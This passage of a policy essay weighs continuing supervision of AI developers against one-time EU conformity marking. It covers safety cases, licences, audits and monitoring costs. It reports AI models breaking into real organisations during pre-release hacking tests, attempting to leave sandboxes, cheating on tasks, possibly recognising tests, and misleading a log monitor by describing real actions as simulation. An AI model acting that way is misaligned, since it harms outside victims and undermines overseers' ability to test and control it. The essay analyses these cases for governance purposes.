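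Cheating on routine tasks is another reasonable candidate for a limit. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, and concluded that a developer's training methods have a large effect. If so, developers can reduce cheating by changing how they train their models, and a limit would give them a reason to do so. They might also train a model to behave well only on tasks that look like the test, so the test scenarios would have to change often.

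The table ranks the risks roughly from easiest to hardest to test. The ranking is a judgement based on the evidence above, and people who work on these tests would probably dispute some of it.

| Risk | What a tester can count | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Answering clearly forbidden requests | Successful attacks per attempt | An agreed limit, and a way to keep up with new attacks |
| Cheating on routine tasks | Share of runs with cheating | An agreed limit and reliable detection |
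| Helping criminals hack | Tasks solved, after an audit for cheating | Proof that a low score means low ability; a link from scores to real attacks |
| Helping to make biological weapons | Correct answers to expert questions | A safe way to test whether the answers would lead to a working weapon |
| Manipulating people on a large scale | Changes of opinion in small experiments | Evidence about effects over months and across millions of users |
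| Escaping human control | Misbehaviour in simulated situations | A test that the model can't tell apart from a real opportunity |

Three of the four kinds of risk in the EU's Code of Practice are in the lower half of the table, and the fourth, cyberattacks, is just above them. A developer can run many useful tests for these risks, but none gives a figure that would let an engineer declare the model safe. The developer would have to work more like the designer of the press and assume that the model will sometimes do the wrong thing. It could limit what the model can reach, require a person's approval for actions that are hard to undo, and ensure that someone can switch the model off. Tests could then check whether each of these safeguards works, a narrower question that often has a clear answer.

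## The case for continuing supervision, and what changes after release

A developer that depends on safeguards, such as human approval for risky actions, has to keep them working after launch. Supporters of continuing supervision therefore want the law to keep applying to the developer for as long as people use its system. They accept that a one-time mark suits a USB hub, which is finished when it leaves the factory. But a developer keeps changing its AI model, so a favourable assessment from January may no longer apply by June. Their case depends on how fast such assessments go out of date, and on whether a supervisor could keep up with the changes.

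### Why supervise the company

In *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, Kaminski and Selbst argue that the Act treats AI systems like lifts or children's toys, because its rules assume that a product has a particular intended purpose. That assumption fits general-purpose systems poorly.

The term "model" is also hard to use in regulation. Developers used to make most of their progress in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Caputo (2025) notes that regulators could roughly predict a model's abilities from the resources used in this stage, but sees growing evidence that this pattern is ending. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of "reasoning" models. They gained their abilities from further training of an existing model, so thresholds designed for pretraining missed them. Future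 models may keep learning while people use them, and it would then be unclear when to apply a rule meant for each new model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that statutes cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. A supervisor could then look at how a company trains, tests and monitors everything it makes. This approach would spare small companies the paperwork, but it would also exempt a small company that adapted somebody else's powerful model for a dangerous purpose.

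### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use and setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers start writing the case when they start designing the system, and keep it current until the system goes out of service.

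Suppose a developer sells an agent that answers a company's email. The developer might claim in its safety case that the agent will not send confidential files to outsiders. Two arguments, each backed by test results, could support this claim: the agent cannot attach a file without an employee's approval, and a monitor blocks messages that contain confidential text. If the developer later replaces the monitor, anyone reading the safety case can see that only the second argument needs new evidence. A CE marking does not show which parts of an assessment a change has invalidated.

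Feakins and colleagues complain that most safety cases for frontier AI cover only the decision to release. Developers test a finished model, find no serious problem, and argue that it is therefore safe. Aerospace engineers also test their products, but their main argument for safety is that they made careful decisions throughout the design. On this view, a developer should have to explain how it chose its training methods as well as report how the model scored.

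Safety cases can also fail. Feakins and colleagues describe "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its writers already wanted to do. They also discuss Greenblatt, a critic of safety cases for AI, who thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Review by an outsider with access to the evidence seems the obvious protection. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 was low. METR thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly, but found weak reasoning in several places. It also warned that the model might have recognised some tests, which would make the results less reliable.

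### Licences and regular audits

Licensing would let the supervisor withhold permission. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes three American agencies that legislators could copy. The aviation regulator certifies finished designs, the medicines regulator controls stages of development, and the nuclear regulator requires separate permissions to build and run a reactor. Under such a scheme, an AI developer would have to make a safety case before development began.

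*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes barring developers from training potentially risky frontier systems unless they submit to oversight. Access to the latest AI chips could depend on taking part, so a company that refused would struggle to train a competitive model. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill in the US Senate is less direct, since results from its federal testing programme would help the government design licensing procedures later, according to Biometric Update.

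The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, would put both the development and the deployment of frontier AI under federal oversight. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that large developers would have to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports. Annual audits can check whether a developer has kept the promises it made the year before, which a single audit before release cannot do.

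### Wind farms need no CE marking

EMC law already contains a form of continuing supervision for fixed installations, which are combinations of equipment assembled for permanent use in one place. The European Commission lists wind turbine stations, industrial plants, telecommunications networks and airport luggage systems as examples.

A fixed installation must meet the same essential requirements as a hub, but it needs no CE marking, declaration of conformity or formal assessment before it starts up, and notified bodies have no role. Whoever builds it must follow good engineering practice and the instructions for each component. A responsible person, identified under national law, must keep the documents available to the authorities for as long as the installation operates.

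Suppose a company builds a wind farm with 20 turbines. Each contains a converter that, like the hub's adaptor, switches electric current rapidly and can disturb radios. The company's engineers use the shielded cables and earthing that the converter's supplier specifies, add filters where the site needs them, and keep a record of all this. If the whole farm consisted of CE-marked apparatus, the *Guide for the EMCD (Directive 2014/30/EU)* would accept the suppliers' instructions for installation, use and maintenance as sufficient documentation.

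Six years later, a radio amateur in the next village complains about a buzz. The authority may now ask the company for evidence that the farm complies and, if appropriate, start its own evaluation. If it finds a breach, the EU directive requires it to impose measures that bring the farm into compliance, such as new filters on the converters.

A deployed AI service is much like the wind farm. Its operator assembles it from a model, filters and tools, runs it on computers the operator controls, and can change any part later. Evidence that the operator must keep for as long as the service runs would be more useful than a declaration made at launch.

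The parallel is weaker than it looks, though. The guide exempts installations because they do not need to move freely around the EU, not because they change often. An AI service, unlike a wind farm, can reach users in every member state on its first day. The engineers can also consult handbooks and technical reports on good EMC practice, while AI developers are still working out what good practice is.

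The biggest difference is that the electromagnetic compatibility authority mostly waits for complaints. Someone whose radio buzzes knows that something is wrong, but people harmed through an AI system may not notice, so a supervisor would have to look for problems itself.

### How long a verdict on a hub lasts

The Rotterdam company's assessment of its hub stays valid for a long time because the hub hardly changes. If the company alters the design, it must keep its declaration up to date. If an importer modifies hubs already on the market in a way that may affect compliance, the importer takes on the manufacturer's duties. A stricter limit in 2029 would not make a hub sold in 2026 illegal.

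EMC law barely covers ageing. Member states must ensure that equipment complies when people install, maintain and use it properly, and the maker must tell customers about any special precautions. But nobody has to test a ten-year-old hub, even though the parts that filter its noise can deteriorate. That seems acceptable for a device that ages slowly and does little harm.

A recall is the last resort. Each hub must carry a type, batch or serial number, and for ten years every business in the supply chain must be able to say who supplied the hubs and which other businesses it supplied them to. These records stop at the last shop, so a recall depends on customers hearing about it and bothering to return a cheap hub. Many probably won't, but each returned hub still removes a source of interference.

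### How long a verdict on a model lasts

A new version can change a model's behaviour much more than a cheaper adaptor changes a hub. In September 2026, Anthropic published results for several of its Claude models on two simulated tests. One was a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, where severely harmful actions included breaking into an outsider's system and planting a malicious program. In the other, the model could finish its tasks only by probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox, a closed test environment.

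| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

From Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, the rate of harmful actions nearly doubled while attempts to leave the sandbox fell by about a quarter. An assessor who repeated only the sandbox test would have reported an improvement. Relying on an old assessment can also make a new version look worse than it is, as with Mythos 5.1, which did much better than Mythos 5 on both tests.

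These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic also doubts that the tests rank its models precisely. But a rise from 22% to 39% is large enough to justify a new assessment, even though the version number increased by only 0.1.

An assessment can also go out of date when the model stays the same. Anthropic tested models without the anti-hacking filters used in its public products, and found that those filters would have stopped three real break-ins by the models. If a developer loosens a filter or connects a model to the internet for the first time, customers can learn much less from earlier results about the product they are using.

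Further training by other companies is harder to track. Anthropic deliberately trained a variant of Opus 4.8 on exercises that encouraged cheating. In a simulation of an attack on Hugging Face, the variant attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the production models did. This is indirect evidence about such companies, which seldom set out to make a model worse, but it shows that extra training can undo a good result.

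The EU's rules may miss many of the changes made to a model after release. Under guidelines the Commission issued in 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company can change how a model behaves with a tiny fraction of that compute.

Continuing supervision is least useful after a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. Interference falls a little with each hub returned, but a single remaining copy of a model is enough to make thousands more. Kaminski and Selbst point out that product law accepts some harm by relying on recalls, but with published weights a recall may not limit the harm.

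### One hiring system, changed five times

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment if it undergoes a "substantial modification" after it goes on the market. A change is substantial if the developer did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it affects compliance with the Act's requirements, or if it alters the intended purpose that the developer assessed.

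Changes the developer planned in advance are therefore exempt. For systems that keep learning after release, the developer must have set the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

Suppose a company launches a program for screening job applicants in January 2028, soon after the rules for such systems start. Its file provides for monthly retraining on new job titles, as long as accuracy stays within a stated range. The rest of the year might go like this:

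| Month | Change | New assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| February | The company retrains the system on new job titles, and accuracy stays within the range | No, because the company planned it |
| April | The company switches to a newer underlying model, which is less accurate for older applicants | Yes, because the file did not provide for it and it affects compliance |
| June | The company adds a calendar that books interviews | No, provided compliance is unaffected |
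| August | The system starts recommending employees for promotion | Yes, because its intended purpose has changed |
| October | A customer retrains the system on its own past hiring decisions, which makes it less accurate | Yes, and the customer takes over the developer's duties |

This is quite a sensible rule, and stricter than a mark given once. But the company decides which row a change belongs in, and for hiring software it also carries out any new assessment itself. It could write a very broad plan in January, such as one allowing any newer model with an overall accuracy above 85%. The April change might then need no new assessment, even though older applicants were worse off. The company could also make ten small changes that each seem harmless but together make the system much worse.

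The same company's general chatbot is not high-risk, so the rule on substantial modification does not apply to it, but the duties for models with systemic risk do apply if the underlying model is large enough. Companies that have signed the Code of Practice must update their report to the AI Office when something seriously undermines their reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. They must also normally update it at least every six months for their most capable models. The EU therefore already has some continuing supervision of frontier models, although a developer could release several versions between regular updates.

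### Break-ins before release

Most of these rules take effect when a product reaches customers. In 2026, several AI models did damage before that.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that the company began after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face on 21 July. Anthropic found three cases in which its models had broken into outside organisations, and later found a fourth. All four happened in hacking exercises that Anthropic runs before release. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access.

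- Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package on PyPI, the public library for software in the Python programming language. It was online for less than an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it. The model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name closely resembled that of its fictional target. It did so in four separate runs, and in one of them it probably deleted a user's account.
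- A research model that Anthropic used only internally scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to give up, but a fault in the test software kept the exercise going. It then took control of an outsider's machine.

None of this involved a product on the market, and the research model was not a product. The AI Act generally exempts testing and development before a model goes on the market, so an assessment tied to market release would have come too late for the victims. It might not have helped later customers much either, since Anthropic concedes that its own pre-release audits "did not warn us" of misbehaviour this serious.

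The training of Mythos 5 is a better argument for supervising the whole company. Anthropic trained one version with exercises designed to teach a model its limits, such as accepting that a task is impossible, and another without them. It released the version without them because staff found it more pleasant to use, and it now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. A supervisor who saw only the finished model would not have known about the choice. But the two versions differed only slightly in Anthropic's tests at the time, so a supervisor who did know might well have agreed with the company.

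The search for incidents also gives some support to outside review. Anthropic's first search missed a batch of runs, which staff noticed only while collecting records to share with METR. The batch included the fourth incident, which happened in January and came to light in August. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in the first report by the end of July, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

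In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, but by September it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had dismissed good evidence that their surroundings were real. METR has agreed to investigate for at least eight weeks, with access to staff and confidential records. The investigation resembles an accident inquiry more than routine supervision, but a permanent supervisor would need much the same access.

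The problem reaches beyond one developer, so a supervisor would have to watch the testers too. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blames the "evaluation supply chain", because the same outside company had built all four exercises and earlier breaches at other laboratories also involved a shared supplier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case where British government testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorised actions online.

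EMC law has a modest precedent for this. A company may demonstrate a product that does not yet comply at a trade fair if it displays a sign saying the product is not for sale and takes adequate measures to avoid disturbance. A similar rule for AI could let developers test unfinished models freely, but require them to check first that the test is cut off from the outside world.

### The cost of watching all the time

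Continuing supervision produces a huge amount of material. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that safety cases which follow a system in real time could overload people with evidence. It also notes that developers lack common standards and reliable software for updating the arguments when a model's behaviour changes.

Anthropic's wider search for incidents covered about 481 million records, and a first scan picked out 9.2 million for closer review. A person who spent one minute on each, working 1,700 hours a year, would need about 90 years. Anthropic had a Claude model do the reading instead. A public supervisor could also use a model this way, but might not want to rely on a developer's own model to judge that developer.

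Automatic monitors also make mistakes. Anthropic tested one that reviews records after the event, and it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident. The model's written reasoning described everything as a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the rate rose to about 50%. Anthropic has since built monitors to block such behaviour as it happens, and they caught it reliably in tests.

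Supporters can reply that the supervisor need not read everything, because the developer could do the monitoring while the supervisor checks samples, tests the monitors with staged misbehaviour and investigates serious incidents. The largest developers can afford this, but the supervisor would still need staff who can judge how good a monitor is.

### Getting too close

A supervisor of AI developers would work with the same few companies for years and depend on their staff for explanations. It might start to see problems as the companies do, or avoid conclusions that would make later meetings with them unpleasant.

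METR's recent work shows how much influence a developer can keep over an outside review. Anthropic could veto publication of one review of its August risk report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It did not use the veto, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments. The terms were better for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research, because METR could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything important. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help rival developers.

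That may be a good reason, but readers have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust. A public supervisor with a legal right of access could read the confidential evidence and decide what to publish.

An article on Lawfare, a legal affairs website, considers a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. Developers could appeal first to a government agency and then to a federal court. The article acknowledges the fear that industry would capture such a body, but argues that the body's governance and its relationship with the agency can guard against this.

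The supervisor can reduce this problem, for example by rotating its staff between companies and having different people decide on penalties. But a small field in which everyone knows everyone else will probably always have it to some extent.

### When to say no

A notified body has to decide at a particular moment whether to issue a certificate, but a supervisor who visits every month can always ask for more information and decide later. Meanwhile the system stays in use, and more customers come to depend on it.

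METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how unclear it can be when to intervene. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. A supervisor could treat this as a reason to stop or to keep watching, depending on how cautious it was.

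The United States may have the opposite problem, a government that blocks releases without saying why. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the government's scheme for early access to new models voluntary "in name only". *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that the administration regularly prevents releases on "unspecified criteria". If so, developers already need something like a licence, but have no published conditions to meet.

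The usual reply is to fix the decision points in advance, as the nuclear regulator does by requiring separate permissions to build and to operate. A developer's permission could lapse after a year, a serious incident or a large rise in capability unless the developer had updated its safety case and the supervisor had accepted the update. Delay would then no longer automatically favour the developer. The developer and the supervisor would still argue about how convincing the new safety case had to be, and no test result could settle that argument for the gravest risks.
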